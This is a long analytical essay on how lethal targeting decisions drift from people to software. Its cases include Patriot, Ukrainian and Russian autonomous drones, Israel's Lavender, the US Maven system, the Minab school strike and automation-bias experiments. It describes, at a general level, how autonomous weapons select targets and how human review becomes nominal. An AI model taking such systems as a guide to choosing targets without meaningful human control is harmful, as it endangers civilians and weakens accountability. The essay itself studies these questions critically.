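The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and released a summary in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. With dozens of batteries observing so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone. The reviewers found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. A heavy missile attack would have required this, but Iraq never mounted one. The reviewers recommended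 giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

The Army kept Patriot and revised how crews used it. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising an automatic weapon takes a great deal of training, and that the Army still underestimated how much.

Patriot's case therefore involved both an explicit decision and some drift. The Army deliberately gave the system an automatic mode for missiles, but it doesn't appear to have decided that crews should defer to software about friendly planes. That habit grew out of training and broad settings. As with the normalization of deviance at NASA, nothing had gone wrong badly enough to expose it.

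### Did practice set the standard?

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, think that weapons like these changed what governments everywhere regard as acceptable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (2021), they distinguish two ways a norm, or standard of appropriate action, can form. Governments can discuss a standard and agree on it, or they can design, test and use weapons in a certain way for so long that the practice becomes the standard without anyone having put it into words. If navies operate automatic guns for decades and nobody objects, giving a person a few seconds to press a stop button comes to count as sufficient control.

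By this reasoning, some norms for autonomous weapons already existed when diplomats began discussing the weapons at the United Nations in 2014. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, argue that technology can set norms before the debates about it have taken place. In a later paper, Bode says the current standard "is not intentional" and attributes it to decades of separate choices about design and use. This claim is very close to the handoff thesis, but it applies to governments in general instead of to one army.

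The practice is widespread. Bode cites an estimate that 89 countries operate air defense systems, and the 2021 article cites a count of at least 154 weapon systems in which automated functions support targeting. Some would be very hard to supervise closely. Russia's S-400, for example, can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once. Operators often have little to do until they suddenly have to act within seconds. Governments that own such weapons have kept them out of the UN discussions by calling them "semi-autonomous" or "legacy systems", so diplomats have not examined whether human control over them is good enough.

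It is harder to show that practice created the norm. Bode's analysis of air defense accidents covers five cases: the two shootdowns of 2003 and the destruction of airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Because all five are failures, they can show how control breaks down but not how often operators catch a mistake.

The 1988 case also supports the opposite conclusion. The captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which had Aegis, ordered the launch that shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Navy investigators found that crew members had reported the plane descending towards them when the ship's Aegis data showed it climbing, so closer attention to the data might have saved the airliner.

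Bode and Huelss infer acceptance mainly from continued use. They write that Patriot's fatal accidents led nobody to question its use, yet they cite the Pentagon advisers' view that the system had too much autonomy. The inquiries did question how the Army used Patriot, but the Army still thought the weapon worth keeping. An army that keeps a weapon after an inquiry may have become used to poor control, or weighed the risk and accepted it. Practice also doesn't always determine what becomes acceptable. Governments banned blinding lasers, one of the historical cases in the 2022 book, before any were fully operational.

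In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that neither armies nor businesses have ever made human control a standard condition for handing tasks to machines. Her example is the F/A-18, whose pilots must keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the plane more safely at that moment. If Kahn is right, automatic air defense didn't lower an older standard. But a navy could sensibly trust a computer to fly a plane and still want a separate decision about whether to let a machine like Phalanx pick what to destroy.

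The US government adopted a general rule in 2012, when Directive 3000.09 included an exemption for supervised defensive weapons. The Navy had approved Phalanx more than thirty years earlier, so the general rule seems to have ratified an established practice. But officials had approved the individual weapons before anyone used them.

People now use the exemption to argue for newer weapons. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief compares it to Ukraine's use of Octopus, a drone designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The comparison is reasonable, since Octopus also attacks machines that arrive too fast and in too many numbers for people to approve every shot. The comparison also supports part of what Bode and Huelss say, because a rule made for guns on ships is shaping opinion about a weapon that its writers had never seen. The precedent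 is a much weaker argument for a drone that attacks trucks on a road, because a truck isn't about to hit anyone and probably has a person driving it.

### From a pilot to a search area

Early in the war in Ukraine, a person usually flew each small attack drone by radio, watching through its camera. Hitting a target with one of these drones takes three to six people, including the commander who approves the attack, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 report by two researchers at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Most such drones are useless if jamming or a hill cuts the radio link.

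The pilots are also in danger. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week while the Russian unit Rubicon was attacking well behind the front line. Frontline Ukrainian units were at 50 to 60 percent of their authorized strength. An army in that position has reason to want drones that need fewer pilots and no radio link.

The first step was software that could finish an attack after the pilot had chosen the target. Soha's *Ukraine sử dụng vũ khí AI để bảo vệ tiền tuyến* reported that by December 2024 Ukraine had fitted drones with its own AI so that they could reach their targets through heavy jamming.

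Automation then spread to more of the flight. In June 2026, Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that interceptor drones were "already autonomously" shooting down Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. According to Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, the system automates 95 percent of the process, but the operator selects the target and gives the order to strike.

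The operator of a Hornet, a Ukrainian drone for striking far behind the front, gives up that choice too. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defense publisher Janes, as saying that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let AI direct them onto military targets they find. The software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. A crew that uses the Hornet this way decides where to look and what kinds of thing to hit, but doesn't choose the individual target. Under the Pentagon's definition, that makes the Hornet an autonomous weapon.

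Hardware and software made for one step can make a later step easy. Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area before diving at a target. Bode found that many of them seem to have a built-in ability to attack without a person's approval, even when their makers describe them as human-controlled. The Turkish company STM once advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" for its Kargu-2. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2s to attack autonomously, STM said that an operator fully controls the drone's missions. Bode thinks that an army at war will eventually use this ability if its weapons have it. The Hornet is at least consistent with that prediction.

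### What each side has in the field

Experts on the subject mention Russia's V2U more than any other weapon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* dates its combat use to February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart that year and found a small commercial Nvidia computer inside. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* relays the agency's findings that the V2U can select targets and that it navigates without satellite signals, by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Not every V2U flight used target selection. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of a New York Times investigation, reports that some test flights tried out only the final approach.

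In May 2026 Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing drones that it makes in large numbers. The drone that killed three people at the Zaporizhzhia gas station in July was one of these. It hit the wall of an apartment building before it could reach the propane tanks and exploded near people sheltering below.

There is good evidence that the software made the final choice, though most of it comes from Ukrainian officials. The drone had no antenna, which proves little by itself because a drone following a fixed route doesn't need one either. But it also carried an Nvidia computer, which a fixed-route drone would have no use for. The computer was not encrypted, and investigators say its code listed the kinds of object the drone was to attack.

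| Weapon | What people choose | What the software does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones with last-stretch guidance (both sides) | The particular target | Completes the attack if the link fails | Routine |
| Octopus (Ukraine) | The rules for interception | Finds and destroys incoming drones | In use, with supervision |
| Hornet (Ukraine) | A rough area | Finds and tracks military targets | In use against supply routes |
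| V2U (Russia) | Varies with the mission | Navigates by camera and can select targets | In combat since February 2025 |
| Molniya with AI (Russia) | A place, such as a gas station | Selects an object of a type it has learned | In use against Zaporizhzhia |

Ukraine has tested a system that is more autonomous than the Hornet. Fedorov told the New York Times that in recent months Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died.

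It is less clear how common such attacks are. In June 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry, said both sides were in the early stages of combat-testing AI that picks its own target, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. In October, an interviewee in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) said it was probably too early to call Russia's use of AI in weapons large-scale, but that Ukrainians were finding a new type of Russian device every two or three weeks.

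By early December, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute was describing AI-equipped Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans, the Russian version of the Shahed, over Kyiv. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* relays his account, including his warning that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors. A drone can carry AI without using it to choose targets, so Lee's remarks don't show how many of these drones selected what they hit.

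Much of the disagreement is over the term "fully autonomous". *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) applies it to the Zaporizhzhia drone, although people chose the gas station. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, but describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where it searches for the target independently. The CSIS researchers write that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy in a drone, but later write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

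The two CSIS statements can both be true only if they refer to different kinds of autonomy. The researchers use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone receives a goal and works out its own route, target and method of attack. The Pentagon's definition requires much less, and both armies have used weapons that meet it. That definition is the relevant one for the handoff thesis, because choosing a target is part of the lethal decision and planning a route is not.

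### The map that became a command system

Delta, Ukraine's main battlefield software, developed very differently from Phalanx. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. It gained other functions as units asked for them, including secure messaging, a way to keep friendly drones from interfering with one another, and live video with AI analysis. The government formally approved Delta for its forces only in February 2023, after soldiers had relied on it through a year of full-scale war.

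Delta now includes an AI tool called Avengers, which can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week from drone and camera video, according to The Cipher Brief. People still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions. The volunteers of 2016 weren't making a decision about targeting. CSIS describes Delta's growth as a series of useful additions, and in its account no senior official ever decided how much of the search for targets software should do. Russia's equivalent, Glaz/Groza, also grew out of requests from the front.

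The CSIS researchers admire this way of building software and think the Pentagon should learn from it, though they also want rules on autonomous weapons to cover such programs. Delta is the best example of drift in either case for the handoff thesis, since the government ratified it only later, in 2023. But the drift was mainly in the work of finding targets. Authority to attack them has moved only to the extent that the people who validate targets no longer make a real choice.

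### A minister who said it openly

Ukraine's drones are different because a senior official said in advance how they would develop. In January 2023, more than a year before the Bakhmut swarm killed anyone, Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step". He said that Ukraine was doing a lot of research on them.

He became defense minister in early 2026 and said then that Ukraine needed to remove drone operators from the battlefield. According to The Cipher Brief, the near-term goal was to let operators work from anywhere in the country, and the ultimate goal was full drone autonomy. Antena 3's *Războiul viitorului* (2026) reported that in March he gave Ukraine's partners access to millions of labeled combat images for training AI and said that the future of war was autonomy.

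A minister with authority over the armed forces publicly announced the aim and paid for steps towards it, so this isn't drift. It also isn't the usual form of deliberate incrementalism, because he made no effort to hide the aim. Nor can it simply be a later ratification, because he first announced the aim before the earliest reported autonomous killing.

Yet by announcing an aim of full autonomy, the minister did not explicitly decide whether a drone may choose a person as its target, how certain the recognition must be, or who answers for a mistake. The units and companies that build and fly the drones may have decided more of these questions in practice than he did. Danylo Tsvok, the head of the ministry's new AI center, also described the aim differently, telling AP (2026) in April that the goal was efficiency on the battlefield and "not about reaching 100% autonomy".

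Russia is harder to classify, because outsiders know little about who approved the V2U or the Molniya tests. Someone must have chosen to train the software to recognize propane tanks, and someone chose to send the drone towards a gas station in a city. But it is not known if or when anyone in Moscow also considered the general question of whether weapons should choose their own targets.

President Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov in July 2026. A lawmaker from Zelenskyy's party attributed the dismissal to clashes with generals and controversial changes to conscription, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle* (2026), so it doesn't look like a rejection of autonomous drones. Fedorov's successor, Yevhen Khmara, has asked European governments to help double the supply of drones by 2027, according to UA.News' *Khmara in Brussels called on the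 EU to scale up drone production*. That goal doesn't address what the drones may decide.

In Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, Fedorov says his removal might delay the reforms but that they had advanced too far to be stopped. If he is right, a policy that one minister openly adopted could continue under another who has never had to decide whether he agrees with it.

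## When does human approval of a target stop being a decision?

Soldiers who use Delta still validate the targets its software finds, and most armies with similar software would say their soldiers do too. In spring 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told a Senate committee that humans make the decisions and that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI. A commander can therefore be responsible for a strike despite playing almost no part in choosing the target.

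Nominal review is human approval that the rules require but that is too fast or too poorly informed to change the outcome. One way to recognize it is to ask whether the officer would probably have noticed and refused if the target had been a mistake. If the strike would have gone ahead anyway, the officer did not make a decision but approved a choice made elsewhere. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

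### Before the officer looks

Suppose a headquarters uses software that examines 50,000 buildings and vehicles, flags 500 as possible targets and ranks them. The headquarters has enough aircraft to strike 50 that day. An officer works down from the top of the list, and by number 60 she has rejected ten targets and approved 50. She approved every strike, but the software had cut 50,000 candidates to the 60 she examined, and she cut those 60 to 50. If the software had ranked the targets differently, she would have examined a different 60 just as carefully, and the strikes would have killed different people.

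Software can also filter the evidence about the targets that do reach her. If her screen shows a summary, a score and a recommended weapon, she may not learn that the identification rests on a single phone number or on a photograph from seven years ago. She can ask for the underlying intelligence, but aircraft are waiting and she has 40 more targets to review. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written explanation, a tired officer will refuse less often, even though she still has the authority to refuse.

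Commanders relied on other people to filter intelligence long before AI. A general in 2003 chose targets from lists that others had drawn up, and rarely saw the raw intelligence. If software takes over the sorting, the general's own decision may be no weaker than before, but analysts no longer decide which buildings go on the list. The general could also ask those analysts how sure they were. Some software can give reasons on request too, but Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation.

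### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known report of nominal review concerns Lavender, an Israeli program for marking people as suspected militants. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the magazines +972 and Local Call, after talking to six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. They said Lavender learned the habits of known militants from surveillance data, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

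People decided how high a score made someone a target and what counted as a militant, and each of those decisions affected far more lives than any single approval. One of Abraham's sources said that when the army used a broader definition of "militant", the program began to flag police officers and civil defense workers.

At first the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and judged about 90 percent of them correct. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists. According to the article in the AI Incident Database, officers did not have to check why the program had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. Common Dreams reported that the same officer claimed to have had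 "zero added value as a human".

Checking that each target was a man made some sense, because the armed groups had no women fighters, so a woman on the list was probably an error. But the check could not catch a man with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. If ten of every hundred names were wrong, as the sample suggested, and all ten belonged to men, the officer would have approved all ten. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700, a rough estimate of how many people the program marked wrongly. It is not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

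The Israeli military denied the central claim. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its information systems are tools to help analysts gather and compare intelligence. According to another entry in the AI Incident Database, it also said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify a target. Some months earlier, it had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

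Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that these accounts partly agree. In both, software examines the data first, but they differ on whether an analyst then does any real vetting. Both could be accurate, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. Over Iraq in 1994, written orders similarly remained in force while helicopter crews ignored them. The six anonymous sources gave detailed accounts of their own work, but they cannot show how the whole army behaved. Records of how long each approval took and how many targets analysts refused would help considerably to settle the matter, but the Israeli military has not published any.

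In Abraham's account, somebody chose the practice by giving the sweeping approval after seeing the results of the sample. Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*, a reprint of the article, quotes an earlier book that Abraham attributes to the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book's author wanted a machine that would remove the "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. If the sources are right, at least some senior officers meant to shorten the human check. That didn't require an autonomous weapon, and +972 Magazine later stressed that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza.

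### Maven, from drone video to target lists

The American system began more modestly. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 so that software could scan the footage first and label objects such as vehicles and people. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes what the project has since become.

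The Maven Smart System puts a yellow box around a possible target in live video. On one screen, an operator can select the target, see which aircraft or missiles could reach it, compare options that an algorithm has ranked, order the strike and watch the result. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Palantir then added large language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, which can look for patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

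Each addition solved a real problem. Analysts first had too much video, then too many separate feeds, and then had to move each target through eight or nine systems before anyone could attack it. The successor to the 2017 labelling program ranks targets and chooses weapons, tasks the original played no part in. CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures cover only speed and staffing, not error rates.

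In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Most of the people no longer needed may not have been exercising much judgment. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and the rest collecting the data. If that was true of the cell in 2003, its 2,000 members did as much analysis as 60 people working on nothing else. Human analysis would then have fallen by much less than the staffing figures suggest, but a cell of 20 could still do at most a third of what the 2003 cell did. The software would have to do the rest, or it would go undone.

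In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. The Guardian reported that it also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans would always make the final decisions.

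The role of each program is less clear. Lyngaas's sources said that tools like Claude had flagged potential targets. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude had not drawn up target lists. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Maven also includes image recognition and other programs, so it could have proposed a target without Claude. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026). They have not said how many of Maven's suggestions officers rejected.

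On March 9, nine days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote a memo making the system a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. He called for AI-enabled decision-making to be the "cornerstone" of the department's plan for connecting its forces. CSIS says the memo dealt with investment, integration and which office should run the program, but doesn't mention anything in it about what an officer must know before approving a target.

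### How long does each target get?

Whether a thousand targets a day is too many to check depends on how many people check them. If 20 reviewers are on duty throughout the 24 hours, they have 20 × 24 × 60 = 28,800 minutes in total, or about 29 minutes for each target. At the 20 seconds per target reported from Gaza, one officer could clear 180 targets an hour and finish all 1,000 in about five and a half hours.

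| Reviewers on duty around the clock | Targets in 24 hours | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 72 minutes |
| 20 | 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| 5 | 1,000 | 7 minutes |
| 1 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 1 | 4,320 | 20 seconds |

The first row is close to the later pace of the Iran campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

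The real times could be very different. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets, and the figure of 20 comes from an exercise in which the members of the cell also had other work. Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. The number of strikes in a day also doesn't show how many reviews took place that day. Planners usually choose fixed sites before a war starts, so one building may have had weeks of scrutiny and another almost none. With the same average, 900 of the 1,000 targets could get ten minutes each and the other 100 more than three hours each.

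More time also helps reviewers little unless they have good information. Suppose the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 targets. Reviewers who have recent information of their own and catch 90 of those errors will still approve ten wrong targets. Reviewers who see only the same misleading data the software used may approve all 100, even with half an hour for each, and would do better with two minutes and a recent photograph.

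Rejection rates can help to identify nominal review, but they are easy to misread. An officer who never refuses a target may be approving everything without checking, or may have software that rarely picks a wrong one. An officer who refuses 100 of the 1,000 at random looks more independent, but would on average stop only ten of the 100 wrong targets. Airports avoid this problem by having computers insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage and counting how many the screeners notice. An army could similarly put targets that it knows to be false into the review queue and count how many its officers refuse.

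Without good records, no one can answer even simpler questions. When asked about strikes that had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI (Hehir, 2026, *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*).

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

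The building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and one from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and brightly painted walls. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database continued to list the school as a Guard facility.

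In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that human error had caused the strike, which many people had immediately blamed on AI (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). CNN's reporting in July supported their account. Its sources said the targeting system had carried warnings that some records were years old and needed checking, and had required a senior officer's approval to add such a site to the strike list. Commanders passed over the warnings for "expediency", according to a Greek account of CNN's report (Sofokleous10, *Με δεδομένα που δεν είχαν ενημερωθεί πάνω από 10 χρόνια*, 2026). *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left many fixed sites for later.

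The evidence that AI contributed comes from a later Bloomberg investigation, in which officials said Pentagon investigators had blamed over-reliance on AI along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. By mid-October the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

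Military Times reported that members of Congress had asked early on whether a human had verified the target. If CNN's and Bloomberg's sources are right, a human approved the target but nobody verified it. Checking that a record is current is part of deciding whether to attack. Some of the staff left that check to Maven, but by its maker's account Maven was not doing it. Neither people nor the machine carried out the check, so it had not passed from one to the other.

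The commanders' approval was still a decision in one important sense. According to CNN's sources, they had a warning and the authority to wait, so they could have changed the outcome. The hurry came from an order for an overwhelming opening attack, and the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one. Software caused neither of these problems. AI may have made it easier to assemble so many targets in the time available, but an overworked staff with an old database could have made the same mistake without it.

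After the Minab attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might miss. These tools could well prevent another attack like it, but they will also give future officers a better reason to leave this part of the check to the software.

### A well-formatted mistake

That spring, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated through the American military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. In September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the claim was false and had come from AI.

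Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and intercepted signals, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely and called off the operation.

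Although this case involved a boarding rather than a strike, and the chatbot was not choosing targets, anyone who approves an attack relies on reports like this one. Readers judge a report partly by how it looks. An official format makes a chatbot's answer look like the work of an analyst who has weighed the evidence, so readers are less likely to doubt it than if they saw it on a chatbot's screen. The officers who prepared the operation had full authority to refuse, but the report gave them no obvious reason to.

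Human review did eventually stop the operation, because somebody checked the claim's source as well as its content. Such checks don't seem to be routine. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed services have no joint standard for catching AI mistakes in targeting. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes another source as saying there was "no real guidance" on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths.

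### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is psychologists' term for trusting a machine's advice too much. The experiment closest to a targeting decision is Colin Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Across its two versions, more than 500 people, some in a laboratory and most online, played the operator of an armed drone. Images flashed past, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then came back without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it showed an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and the participant could reconsider.

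The robot guessed at random, but when it disagreed with people, they reversed their choice in most cases, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger version of the study. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent after they heard from the robot. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians and of destruction caused by drone strikes, and had urged them to treat the task as real.

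So people will change a decision to kill, at least in a simulation, on worthless advice. But the participants were not soldiers, and they had only a fading memory to weigh against the robot's opinion, whereas an officer with a file can reread it. The experiment is much closer to a 20-second approval than to a 29-minute review, and we can infer little from it about what trained officers would do with more time and evidence.

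Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment to find out who would defer to an AI system and when (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). About 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some received a recommendation from what they were told was a human analyst or an AI system, with varying descriptions of how well trained or tested it was. Participants could then change their answer.

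People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how often people changed their answers. This is good evidence that overtrust is not a fixed human trait, and it gives armies a reason to train people thoroughly, since a short introduction to AI might increase overtrust. But the sample represented the general public. Officers know more about aircraft, work under orders, and see the same system succeed or fail over many months, and the experiment could not test the effects of these differences.

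Wrong advice from a machine can mislead even experienced professionals, though less often than their less experienced colleagues. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced group rated about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated about 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong.

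Training in the use of AI may not solve the problem either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they did not have to follow. The group that got sound advice throughout scored about 85 percent, while the group that got deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73 percent. The study was small, and diagnosing a written case is very different from approving a target, but the doctors, like officers, had professional training and some instruction in the tool.

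A study of Dutch police provides contrary evidence. In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow advice that matched their own professional judgment and did not blindly accept the rest. Explaining how the system reached its recommendations did not affect their trust. Armed professionals can evidently disagree with software. The danger in their case was software that confirmed what they already believed, and at Minab the database listed the school as a military site and the people planning the attack also believed it was one.

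An officer who accepts all of a program's advice can do better than one who ignores it. This would be true if the program were right about 90 percent of targets and a hurried officer working alone were right about 70 percent. The officer could then improve on the program only by noticing which of its answers were wrong. An army could therefore argue that quick approval kills fewer of the wrong people than slow human judgment, and it might be right for some kinds of target. But that is an argument for letting the software choose, and an army that makes it can't also point to the officer's approval as proof that a human decided.

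None of these experiments tested trained targeting officers on the systems they use in war. Armies could run that test by putting false targets in the queue and varying the review time. They have the officers, the software and many old targets whose true identity they now know.

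## How can a contract move authority over lethal force?

When a military buys a program that proposes targets for officers to approve, its contract with the supplier may limit how the program is used. A contract can remove someone who might have objected to a use, though it doesn't by itself hand a lethal decision to a machine. If the supplier gives up its right to forbid a use, a unit no longer has to persuade the supplier and needs only its own superiors' permission to start. In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove suppliers' limits from all its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits.

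### From prototypes to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two-year contracts worth up to $200 million each (Bowden, 2025, *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*). The announcement was vague about what the money was for, using phrases such as "joint mission essential tasks in our warfighting domain" (quoted in Task & Purpose). The contracts paid for prototypes, so the officials who signed them had little reason to consider whether AI should choose targets.

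According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic was ahead of the other three because it had linked its model, Claude, to software from Palantir, which was already approved for classified work. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these two prohibitions as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon had not treated the prohibitions as a danger, and had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work while they were in force.

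That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant for all three million department staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

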